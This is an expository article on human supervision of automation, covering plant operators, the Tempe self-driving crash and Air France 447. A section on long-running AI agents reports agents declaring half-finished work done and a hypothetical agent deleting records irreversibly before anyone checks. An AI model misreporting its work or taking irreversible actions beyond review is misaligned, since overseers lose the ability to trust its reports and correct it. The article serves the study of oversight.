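# Human oversight of long-running automated systems in industry and transport

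## Supervising automated operations: the basic ideas

In human oversight of an automated system, people are responsible for what the machine does but do not do its task themselves. Control-room operators oversee refineries and power stations, pilots oversee autopilots, and a growing number of people oversee software agents that write code or answer mail. Much of the older research comes from human factors, the field between engineering and psychology that studies how people work with machines, and it deals mostly with aircraft and process plants. The practical question is whether a person should approve each action, watch and step in, wait to be called, set limits beforehand or check the results.

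When a computer takes over control of an industrial process, the operator's job changes from adjusting the process to watching it in case the computer gets something wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) reports that operators who controlled a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. It also describes an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process back to manual. This made sense, because operators who keep in practice know they can take over when they must, while a job of only watching combines boredom with heavy responsibility.

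This new job is called supervisory control. A person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and intervenes, while the system does the moment-to-moment control. Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who gave the idea its standard form, divided the supervisor's work into five functions. The supervisor plans the task, instructs the computer (Sheridan's word was "teaches"), monitors the automatic action, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result. In a resin plant, that might mean choosing a temperature profile for the batch, entering it, watching the reactor heat up, cutting the heat if the temperature rises too fast, and changing the recipe for tomorrow. Only the monitoring and intervening happen while the machine runs. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies the five functions to AI agents. It argues that the more a process runs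 itself, the less a supervisor can follow it without undoing the gain from automating it, so the emphasis shifts to planning and instructing before the run and learning after it.

### Five positions for the supervisor

A person can supervise from five positions, which differ in what the person sees and when the person can act.

| Position | What the person sees | When the person can act |
|---|---|---|
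| Approver ("in the loop") | One proposed action, with whatever data and reasons come attached | Before the action takes effect; the system waits |
| Monitor ("on the loop") | The live state of the process, through displays and alarms | At any moment of the run; the process does not wait |
| On-call helper | A request, and the part of the situation transmitted with it | Once the request arrives |
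| Limit-setter | Plans, test results and records of earlier runs | Before the run |
| Reviewer | The finished work and the log | After the run, on whatever is still reversible and on the next run |

The approver has the most formal power but often the narrowest view. Approval also takes effort that can outweigh its benefit. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer aid, because the operator made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. When approvers receive many requests and nearly all are harmless, they pay less attention to each one, a problem known as approval fatigue. A monitor sees far more than an approver, but only while paying attention. An on-call helper can serve many machines, but only with problems the machines detect; a vehicle that misreads the road without detecting a problem will not request help. Limit-setters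 can work without hurry but must foresee what will matter. Reviewers have the best information because they know how the run turned out, but they get it too late to change that run.

Most real arrangements mix these roles. Baum and colleagues use the example of a research-group leader whose software agent sorts her mail, drafts routine replies and schedules meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. She is a limit-setter when she decides beforehand what is confidential and which items the agent must pass to her, an on-call helper when such an item arrives, and a reviewer when she reads the logs and rewrites the rules. She could also insist on approving every letter to a journalist. They argue that she cannot approve everything, because she would then be making each decision herself instead of delegating. This is hard to dispute, but their own proposal, which relies mainly on limits set in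 advance, is a philosophical argument, and they report no trial of it. They acknowledge that it can fail when the limits are written, when they are translated into something the agent can follow, when the agent has to comply with them, and when its work is inspected afterwards.

### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known attempt to grade such arrangements is older than any of these agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators, and set out ten levels of automation:

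1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by laying out the options.
3. The computer lays out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not take it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and gives the person enough notice to stop it.
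7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and itself determines whether to report.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all and, if it does the job, whether to report.

At level 5 the person approves the machine's actions, and at level 6 the person monitors them and can veto them. From level 7 to level 9 the machine's share of the work stays the same, and the levels differ only in what it reports to the person.

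Intermediate levels of automation gave designers a useful alternative to assigning each task either to the person or to the machine, as they had tended to do. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experimental paper on a dynamic control task, describes these levels as a way to keep operators involved, so that they know more about the process and take over more effectively.

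A single scale is inadequate, though, when a machine automates different parts of a job to different degrees. For example, two air-defence displays might both leave the decision to fire to an officer. One shows raw radar returns, while the other sorts the returns, labels some as hostile and ranks them. Both displays have the same low level of automation if the scale measures only who decides. But the officer using the second display gets most of the relevant beliefs from the computer, and may have no way to check them. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split the job into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and gave each its own level of automation. The second display has high automation in the first two stages and low automation in the last two. This distinction matters most for approvers, because a free choice between options is worth little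 when the same machine has supplied every fact about them.

Zhu and Cai (2026) make a similar complaint about AI agents in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*. They object to ranking agents on a single scale of autonomy, and separate what an agent has permission to change, how long its goals and credentials persist, and how directly its actions affect the outside world. They argue that a coding agent whose work passes through tests and version control can be easier to verify than a stronger general model that clicks through someone's account.

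### What supervisors lose track of

At any level of automation, a supervisor needs to know what is going on. The engineer Mica Endsley defined situation awareness in three levels: noticing what is happening, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. For example, an operator notices that a tank is 70 per cent full and rising by 2.5 points a minute. The inflow has not changed, so the operator understands that something is blocking the outlet. The operator then foresees that the tank will overflow in twelve minutes. An operator can succeed at the first level and fail at the others, which is likely if the display shows only that the tank is 70 per cent full.

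Four other terms describe ways supervision goes wrong. The out-of-the-loop problem is the slower and poorer response of people who must take over a process they have not been controlling. For example, a driver who has let the car steer for an hour brakes late after having to take back control. Complacency is checking an automated system too little because it has usually worked, as when an operator stops using a dipstick because the level gauge has agreed with it for three years. Automation bias is following a system's advice or display despite other evidence that it is wrong, as when a driver passes a closure sign at a junction and turns into the closed road because the navigation screen marks it as open. A mode error is acting as if the system were in one operating mode when it is in another. For example, a pilot enters 3.3 for a descent angle in degrees while the autopilot is in a mode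 that treats the entry as 3,300 feet a minute, and the aircraft descends about four times as fast as the pilot intended.

These labels describe lapses better than they explain them. Complacency in particular can be a reasonable policy that occasionally misses a fault, since a person who rechecked a reliable gauge every five minutes would neglect something else. Experiments have measured how automation changes people's monitoring, but the reasons to expect problems were clear before most of those results were available.

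### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argued that designers regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove him, but that their own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also automate what they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks for which nobody may have planned any support. The main ones are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

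Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, which decays without use. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while novices make it swing around the target. An expert who has spent years watching may now control the process like a novice, and then cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction.

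Diagnosis requires knowledge, which people retrieve well only if they use it often and which they acquire mainly by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills. Good decisions also depend on an up-to-date understanding of the plant's state. This takes time to build, which is why the manual operators came in early, and a person who must act at once has little information to go on.

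Monitoring an automated plant is also hard. Citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for only about half an hour. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but someone must then notice when the alarms fail. Managers can make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Nobody can check the computer's decisions in real time, because the company installed it to make them better and faster than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was too weak for the original job, it is an odd standard to apply to the computer.

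Her last premise is that an operator takes over when something is already wrong, and so needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. Automation leaves the operator with less skill and more to do. This leads to the paper's central paradox, that automating a process gives the operator a task that only someone already in control of the process could do. The systems that fail least often may need the most spending on training.

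The argument rests on other people's studies and on examples from the plants of the time, and it gives no estimate of how often takeovers fail. The half-hour limit applies to sources on which almost nothing happens, and many control rooms are busier. Bainbridge allowed for this, noting that operators who handle frequent alarms get practice during their normal work. She proposed ways to support operators rather than remove them from the control room: a short spell of hands-on control in every shift, simulators where that was impractical, automatic systems that fail obviously, and computers that reach decisions by steps and at a speed the operator can follow, even if this makes them less efficient. She also thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) develops this point, arguing that most of the discipline's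 remedies work because of the variability in human performance that it tends to treat as a liability.

### The time available

Much of this comes down to a comparison of two durations. An intervention is useful only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible,

where the time to act includes the delay before the action takes effect.

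Suppose that a cooling pump fails and the reactor it serves becomes dangerous after 20 minutes. An alarm sounds after 3 minutes. The operator takes 7 minutes to trace the problem to the pump, 2 to choose between a standby pump and a shutdown, and 3 to start the standby pump. The flow is restored 15 minutes after the failure, with 5 minutes to spare. An operator who has been out of the loop might need 15 minutes instead of 7 to find the fault, because they must first work out what the plant is doing. The flow would then be restored after 23 minutes, which is 3 minutes too late.

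The operator can also lose the margin before the alarm sounds. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can hide a failure by correcting for it. If the controller keeps opening the cooling valve wider, the temperature stays normal until the valve is fully open. If this delays the alarm by 6 minutes, even the well-informed operator needs 21 minutes in total, but only 20 are available.

If a process becomes dangerous in 5 seconds, an operator who takes a second to notice and a second to press a button has less than 3 seconds to understand the problem and decide what to do, because the machine must also stop within the 5 seconds. That may be enough for a drilled response to a signal with a single meaning, but it is too short for a diagnosis, and an operator who was looking elsewhere has no time left. For failures this fast, Bainbridge demanded a reliable automatic response whatever the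 cost, and held that if none is possible and the consequences are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Such processes often have independent protection, a separate device that brings the process to a safe state without relying on the main controller or the operator. People still control such a process by setting its limits, choosing the device's trip point months in advance.

The condition affects the other positions differently. It still applies to an approver when the system waits for a decision but the physical process continues, as with a chemical reaction or an aircraft in flight, because the wait uses up the available time. On-call helpers start with little or no knowledge of the situation, so understanding it takes up most of their total response time. A reviewer who checks the work once a day is too late to correct anything that becomes irreversible within a day.

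### Agents that work for hours

AI agents add a different kind of process to supervise. A long-horizon agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps over hours or days, choosing its own actions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines the horizon of a task as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions needed to finish it. Horizon is therefore a property of the task, separate from how much text a model can read at once or how much it retains between sessions.

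Progress in AI agents is usually measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

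METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the 27 hours are human hours and measure a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can be left alone. It adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent five times as fast as a person would finish 27 hours' work in under five and a half hours, and a supervisor reading along at human speed would fall behind almost at once. The agent also fails half the time on tasks of this length, so someone has to check which attempts failed. Zhu and Cai add that many deployments require a success rate far above 50%. In January, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software, a large enough difference that a software figure should not be applied to a refinery.

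Long unattended runs limit what a supervisor can know, because each step depends on earlier ones that the supervisor did not see. A plant operator who comes in late can at least read the temperature, but someone who opens an agent's work at step 400 finds files, messages and a summary written by the agent. Chen and colleagues describe agents that lose track of an earlier decision, drift from the goal they were given, or declare a half-finished job done. In the last case the agent's own report is wrong, which is why Zhu and Cai count a result as verifiable only if evidence from outside the model's account can confirm it.

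The timing condition can fail here without any emergency. For example, an agent reorganising a company's records might classify several thousand entries as duplicates in its second hour, delete them, and spend six more hours building on what is left. If the database keeps each backup for four hours, a supervisor who checks at the end of the eighth hour will find tidy records and passed tests, but the last copy of the missing entries will have expired two hours earlier.

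## Experiments on people who monitor automation

Bainbridge's half-hour limit came from studies in which people only had to watch, but pilots and plant operators usually have other work to do at the same time. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured how well people monitor automation while doing other tasks. Forty people took part in two experiments with a simple flight simulation on a personal computer, in four sessions of 30 minutes each. In the main experiment, participants had to steer to keep a marker on target, manage fuel and look after a set of gauges, all at the same time. A computer routine detected and corrected gauge malfunctions, but it sometimes missed one, which the participant then had to notice and deal with.

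Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The automated routine caught 14 of them at its high setting and 9 at its low setting. The routine stayed at one setting throughout for some participants and alternated every ten minutes for others. The groups began to differ after about 20 minutes. Participants with the alternating routine noticed about 82 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 33 per cent for those with a constant routine.

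When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the failures, whether the automation's reliability was constant or alternating. Evidently they could see the malfunctions, and the length of the session had not worn them out. They missed more failures when other tasks competed for their attention. A marker drifts off target within seconds if nobody steers, but a person who ignores the gauges for a minute usually loses nothing. When reliability is constant, the person keeps finding that the gauges need little checking and settles into checking them rarely. Alternating reliability disrupts that habit, because in every other block the automation misses seven malfunctions instead of two.

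"Complacency" may be too simple a name for this. It fits the people whose automated routine detected 14 of 16 malfunctions, but others in the constant condition had a routine that missed seven in every block, which gave them plenty of evidence that it was poor. Even the better routine failed once every five minutes on average, far more often than most industrial equipment. People tend to miss an automated system's first failure and do better on later ones, so detection rates would probably be lower in a plant where the automation fails once a year.

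### Situation awareness after a failure

Someone who notices a failure must still take over. Endsley and Kiris studied this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made decisions in a navigation task, some on their own and others with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a problem. Depending on the participant, the system either recommended a choice, acted once the person agreed, acted unless the person objected, or decided alone. The system then failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

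The researchers measured workload, situation awareness and how long people took to decide after the automation failed. People who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked manually. They could still report the basic facts of the situation, but they did worse on understanding it, the second of Endsley's levels of situation awareness. More automation did not reduce their workload. People who kept more control over the decisions lost less situation awareness.

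The paper considers several possible causes, including poor vigilance and changes in feedback, and concludes that a shift from active to passive processing is the most likely. Someone choosing a route has to work out how its length, hazards and fuel use affect each other, but someone watching a computer choose can read the same figures without relating them. This explanation fits the results and suggests that adding more data to a display may do little for a supervisor who has no reason to think about it.

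### Eighteen experiments together

Later researchers named the general pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe it as a trade-off in which more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, by Onnasch, Wickens and two co-authors.

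The analysis covers 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Tasks were divided into four stages, from gathering information to acting, and a design counted as more automated if it automated later stages or did more of the work at a given stage. Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the designs by degree of automation, with manual work at zero. They then ranked the same designs by their results, giving equal ranks where differences were not statistically significant. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from +1 for the same order to −1 for the opposite order.

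Suppose an experiment compares three designs. People recover significantly worse from failures of the most automated one, and the other two do not differ significantly. Two of the three possible pairs then show worse recovery with more automation and the third is a tie, which gives a tau of −0.82. Tau would be the same whether recovery took a second or a minute longer, so the averages below measure how consistently an effect appeared, not how large it was.

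| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | With more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
| Performance after a failure | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower |

The evidence is strongest for the benefit to routine performance. The effect on workload just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the loss of situation awareness just reached it. Awareness fell in five experiments and rose in two, including the 1999 experiment on a dynamic control task. The other four experiments showed no effect.

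Six experiments compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also recommended or chose an action. The trade-off was much sharper in these experiments, with a tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. A plausible reason is that choosing an action forces a person to understand the situation. An air traffic controller with a display of likely conflicts must still compare the possible instructions, and in doing so learns where each aircraft is going. If the computer supplies a single instruction to approve, the controller can skip that work, and will lack the knowledge it provides when the computer fails. The meta-analysis links this to the generation effect, in which people remember things better when they have produced them themselves.

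Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, though, so the evidence for the −0.90 is much weaker than its size suggests. It is still reasonable to advise that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. The meta-analysis found no middle level of automation that brought the benefits without any of the drawbacks, although some earlier researchers had hoped there would be one.

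### Whether the trade-off holds for experts

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of the Halden nuclear research project in Norway, doubt that these results apply to experienced operators in complex workplaces. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students, and that one of those four tested military personnel on tasks outside their expertise. They compared these four with their own nuclear experiment and found little sign of the trade-off.

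Their comparison has a weakness because they used the meta-analysis's scoring method, which counts a difference as zero if it is not statistically significant. Calhoun and colleagues tested six people, and Cummings and Mitchell tested three in each condition. With so few people, a score of zero is likely even if the effect is real. Metzger and Parasuraman tested 20 air traffic controllers, who tended to do better without an unreliable aid than with it, but the difference was not significant.

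The nuclear evidence comes from realistic control-room simulators. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four studies. In one, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers selected 17 probable out-of-the-loop events for experts to examine, and concluded that performance had not declined as expected. In another, they tried to grade six scenarios by how automated they were, but could justify almost any grading depending on how they counted the controllers, protections and automatic programs. This is a problem for the whole approach, because a designer cannot apply a rule about more and less automation without knowing which plant has more.

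A third study found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on how people handled failures. Its participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system, so it is poor evidence about control-room crews.

The remaining study, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), is much better evidence. It tested eight licensed crews in a full-scale simulator as they carried out procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, using a computerised procedure aid that ranged from manual to highly automated. During the work, a valve failed to close. More automation did not measurably harm the crews' handling of the failure, and their situation awareness scores went up.

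Wickens and colleagues replied that the study did not test the lumberjack effect, which concerns failures of the automation, because the procedure aid kept working and the fault was a stuck valve. This objection is only partly convincing. An operator's job is largely to notice things like stuck valves, and it is worth knowing whether an aid dulls that ability. But the study cannot show how the crews would have coped if the aid had given them a wrong step.

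The objection to the awareness measure is stronger. After each scenario, operators filled in a questionnaire about which process parameters were important. A person can know that a valve's position matters without knowing that the valve is open, and by the end of a scenario the crew may have worked out what happened. The operators' own ratings also conflicted with the headline result. With more automation, they reported more out-of-the-loop problems and poorer cooperation with the system. Wickens and colleagues also complained that the study did not measure routine performance, which leaves half of the supposed trade-off untested.

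The study also had only eight crews. In a simple comparison of two settings, that gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. A smaller but still dangerous effect could easily have gone unnoticed. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the critique and kept to their conclusion. They see null results as informative and suspect that the effect outside the laboratory is trivially small. They may be right, but eight crews are too few to establish it.

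Experts probably do better than students. In most laboratory studies the automation fails at random, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when. Experienced operators may know that a particular controller is unreliable during start-up and watch it more closely then, and crew members can catch each other's lapses. But professionals are affected too. Wickens and colleagues note that aviation accident reports often name lost situation awareness and related problems as possible causes. These reports leave out cases where crews recovered without trouble, so they can't be used to measure how much automation raises the risk. The trade-off is fairly well supported for people who work alone on a recently learned task, but its size among trained crews is unknown.

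Newer experiments at Halden address the complaint about the valve more directly. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes scenarios in which automation hides a process fault or automatic systems work against each other. The operators take part one at a time, which makes the experiments easier to run but removes the teamwork that made the earlier studies realistic.

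### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over when necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report on the crash in 2019.

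The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict her path. It detected the imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, it had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, so the warning sounded with 0.2 seconds left.

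The safety driver was looking down at a phone streaming a television programme. She looked up about one second before the impact, and had spent roughly a third of the trip looking away from the road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The distances support this, because at about 44 miles an hour the car would cover 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard can stop in just under 60 metres.

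Until October 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to supervise the driving and another to log events. It then removed the second person. A camera recorded the remaining driver, but managers rarely reviewed the footage. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's distraction by her phone. It listed Uber's weak supervision of its drivers and its failure to address complacency among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber went back to two people in each car and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time.

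The Uber driver's circumstances resemble the multi-task condition of the 1993 study, in that the automation usually coped and something else competed for her attention. However, the 1993 participants neglected the gauges for other assigned work, while the driver chose to watch a programme. Still, Uber had relied on one person to stay alert through long stretches in which the car needed no help, and had removed the colleague most likely to notice when she stopped watching the road. Studies of partly automated driving in general are less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) cites some studies that report a marked increase in glances away from the road and some that find drivers' workload stays about the same as in manual driving.

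### People who supervise AI systems

Research on AI agents has adopted the older theory faster than it has repeated the experiments. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI weakens the abilities people need to oversee it. It reports no experiment of its own, but it cites a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues of experienced software developers who supervise coding agents. The developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became distant from the code they had to review.

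These shortcuts differ from the lapses of 1993, when people stopped looking at the gauges. A developer who reads the plan and checks the test results is still looking, but the plan and results may not show the error, so studying them more closely might not help.

Mitchell and colleagues claim that people lose track of a task while an agent does it, which a single session could show. They also claim that people lose their skills after long reliance on AI, but testing this would take months of follow-up and a comparison group that kept working by hand. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which developers train agents on people's approvals, and careless approvals could teach the agents to repeat whatever tired supervisors let through.

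Testing practice has left out much of this. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices. They identify the difficulty of supervising agents as a problem but do not assess it, because that would require methods for studying human subjects, which were outside their review. They add that nobody can judge whether an operator relies on a system too much or too little without knowing how well the system performs. The 1993 experimenters knew exactly how well their routine performed, because they had set it to catch either 14 or 9 of 16 malfunctions. An agent that carries memory between sessions may perform differently a week later, so anyone repeating the experiment with agents would need to keep the agents' behaviour constant, perhaps by showing every participant the same recorded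 runs.

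## Air France 447: control handed back without warning

The two pilots at the controls of Air France flight 447 were awake and watching their instruments when the autopilot disconnected, unlike the driver at Tempe, who was looking at a phone. Their Airbus A330 had left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs those minutes from flight recorders recovered from the seabed in 2011.

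The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes earlier. The copilot in the right-hand seat, who was 32 and had 807 hours on the type, was flying, while the copilot on the left, who had 4,479 hours, was monitoring. The autopilot was holding 35,000 feet, in cloud and light turbulence, among the storms that form near the equator.

### From the disconnection to the impact

The A330 measures its airspeed with three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably collected inside the probes faster than the heaters could melt them, so the measured pressure fell, and the displayed speed with it. Such blockages usually clear by themselves in a minute or two.

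| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The autopilot disconnects, and the automatic thrust control follows. The flying pilot takes over and pulls the nose up. |
| 5 to 8 s | The stall warning sounds twice, for about a second or less each time. |
| 11 s | The monitoring pilot remarks that they have lost the speeds. |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display is correct again, at 223 knots. |
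| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The flying pilot selects full thrust and keeps pulling back. |
| About 60 s | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet. |
| 97 s | The captain returns. Within seconds the speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops. |
| About 130 s | The flying pilot pushes the nose down. The speeds become valid and the warning resumes. |
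| 263 s | The aircraft hits the sea. |

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. The flying pilot's inputs made the aircraft climb at up to 7,000 feet a minute, a rate it could reach at that height only by losing speed. The aircraft slowed, stalled and fell at about 10,000 feet a minute. At the last recorded values, its nose was 16 degrees above the horizon.

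### What the change of control law removed

On an A330, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. Under normal law, the computers limit how far the aircraft can pitch, bank and slow down, so it will not stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

These limits depend on airspeed data. The flight-control computers normally use the middle value of the three measured speeds, and if that value drops by more than 30 knots in a second, they switch to a control law called alternate 2. The stick then works much as before in pitch, but without the protection against stalling. In roll, it moves the control surfaces directly, so the aircraft responds differently than the pilot is used to. The flying pilot spent the first seconds correcting a roll with large side-to-side stick movements while also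 pulling back.

The check that triggered the change of control law is designed to detect events such as several Pitot probes icing up at once. The computers had therefore registered a pattern typical of the actual fault, but the ECAM, the screen that lists failures, showed the crew only its consequences: the loss of the autopilot and automatic thrust control, and the change of control law. It displayed no message that the airspeed readings were unreliable.

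### Why the stall warning started and stopped

Under alternate law the pilots had a stall warning instead of stall protection. A synthetic voice says "stall", followed by a cricket sound, when the angle of attack passes a threshold. The threshold is lower at high speed, and in cruise it is only about 1.5 degrees above the normal angle of attack.

The blocked probes interfered with this warning too. When all three speeds read falsely low, the computers applied the threshold for slow flight, about 10 degrees, and the warning stopped. The BEA calculated that the second of the two brief warnings should have lasted about two seconds longer, and that another should have followed. The crew heard only parts of the warning, and the monitoring pilot asked what the noise was.

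The flight computers treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silence the stall warning when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. The angle-of-attack sensors need airflow to work, so this rule prevents false alarms. Later, in the deep stall, the speed probes met the air at such an angle that the measured speeds fell below the limit, and the warning stopped while the angle of attack was above 40 degrees. When the flying pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the warning returned. A pilot who judged his actions by the sound could have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall.

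Nobody knows whether he concluded that. The warning restarted ten times after the captain's return, and the BEA matched two of the restarts to nose-up inputs, so the signal was erratic rather than consistently reversed. The BEA says only that the stops and starts made it harder for the captain to work out what was happening.

### What the crew perceived, understood and expected

Endsley's three levels of situation awareness help separate the crew's problems. At the first level, perception, both pilots noticed the wrong speeds within about 11 seconds. They could also read their altitude, pitch and rate of climb. The monitoring pilot did so, telling his colleague "according to all three you're climbing" and telling him several times to descend. Other cues were missing or drowned out. The cockpit had no display of angle of attack, and an altitude alert, a musical chord, sounded for 34 of the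 first 46 seconds. Neither pilot could easily see how the other was moving his stick, which on this aircraft is on the outer side of each seat.

Neither copilot ever mentioned the stall, though the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and the airframe was shaking. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast. He cut the thrust shortly before the long warning began, later said he had the impression that they had speed, and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The wind noise and an arrow on the speed display that briefly indicated acceleration were consistent with that belief. The ECAM gave a maximum speed but no minimum. He may also have made a mode error, acting as if the normal protections were still working, although his colleague had read out the change to alternate law.

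The flight director, which draws bars showing a pilot where to point the aircraft, made things worse. The bars vanished when the speeds disagreed and reappeared automatically whenever two speeds matched. At 21 seconds they came back with a target climb rate of 6,000 feet a minute, roughly what the aircraft was already doing, and later the target was 1,400. When the long stall warning began, the bars indicated that the pilot should raise the nose slightly.

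The flying pilot's actions suggest that he expected full power and a raised nose to get the aircraft out of trouble. The stall-warning procedure for take-off called for full thrust and a pitch of 12.5 degrees, but engines that have power to spare at take-off have very little at 37,500 feet. The monitoring pilot was waiting for the captain. When the captain came in, his two colleagues told him they had lost control and had tried everything. He had not seen the climb that would have explained the loss of control.

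This account is largely inference. The pilots said little about their intentions, and the BEA attributed to them the beliefs that best fitted the recorded inputs. The recordings support the first level of the account better than the other two.

### Whether the pilots had forgotten how to fly

The BEA's report gives some support to the common explanation that years of autopilot use had left the crew unable to fly by hand. In a simulation with no stick input, the aircraft rolled slowly and its pitch and altitude changed little. The BEA calls the flying pilot's actual inputs abrupt and excessive. It attributes his first pull on the stick to surprise, and perhaps to an attempt to regain 300 feet that the altimeter falsely showed as lost, but finds it much harder to explain why he kept pulling. The bad flying lasted well beyond the few seconds that startle could plausibly explain.

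The BEA examined 13 earlier flights in which Airbus A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. Those crews did no better than the Air France crew at diagnosis, but they survived because they kept the aircraft steady until the ice cleared. None appears to have carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four did not identify the problem. The stall warning sounded on nine of the flights, and crews who heard it in such incidents tended to doubt it. Apart from some deliberate descents, however, the crews kept within about 1,000 feet of their altitude.

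So the difference lay in how the crew handled the aircraft, though another crew had at first reacted similarly. On a flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in 2003, which the BEA left out of the 13 because there was no crew report, both pilots pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. The stall warning sounded several times, and the pilots responded by pushing forward hard. They stayed within 600 feet of their altitude.

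The pilots may never have learned the skills they are said to have forgotten. Both copilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator some months before, but crews trained for it at low altitude and without the stream of ECAM messages that the pilots faced over the Atlantic. The BEA found that crews lacked practical training in flying by hand at high altitude, where the air is thin and small movements of the stick have large effects. Their theory courses had also taught that flying too fast was as dangerous as flying too slowly, which is out of date for an aircraft like the A330.

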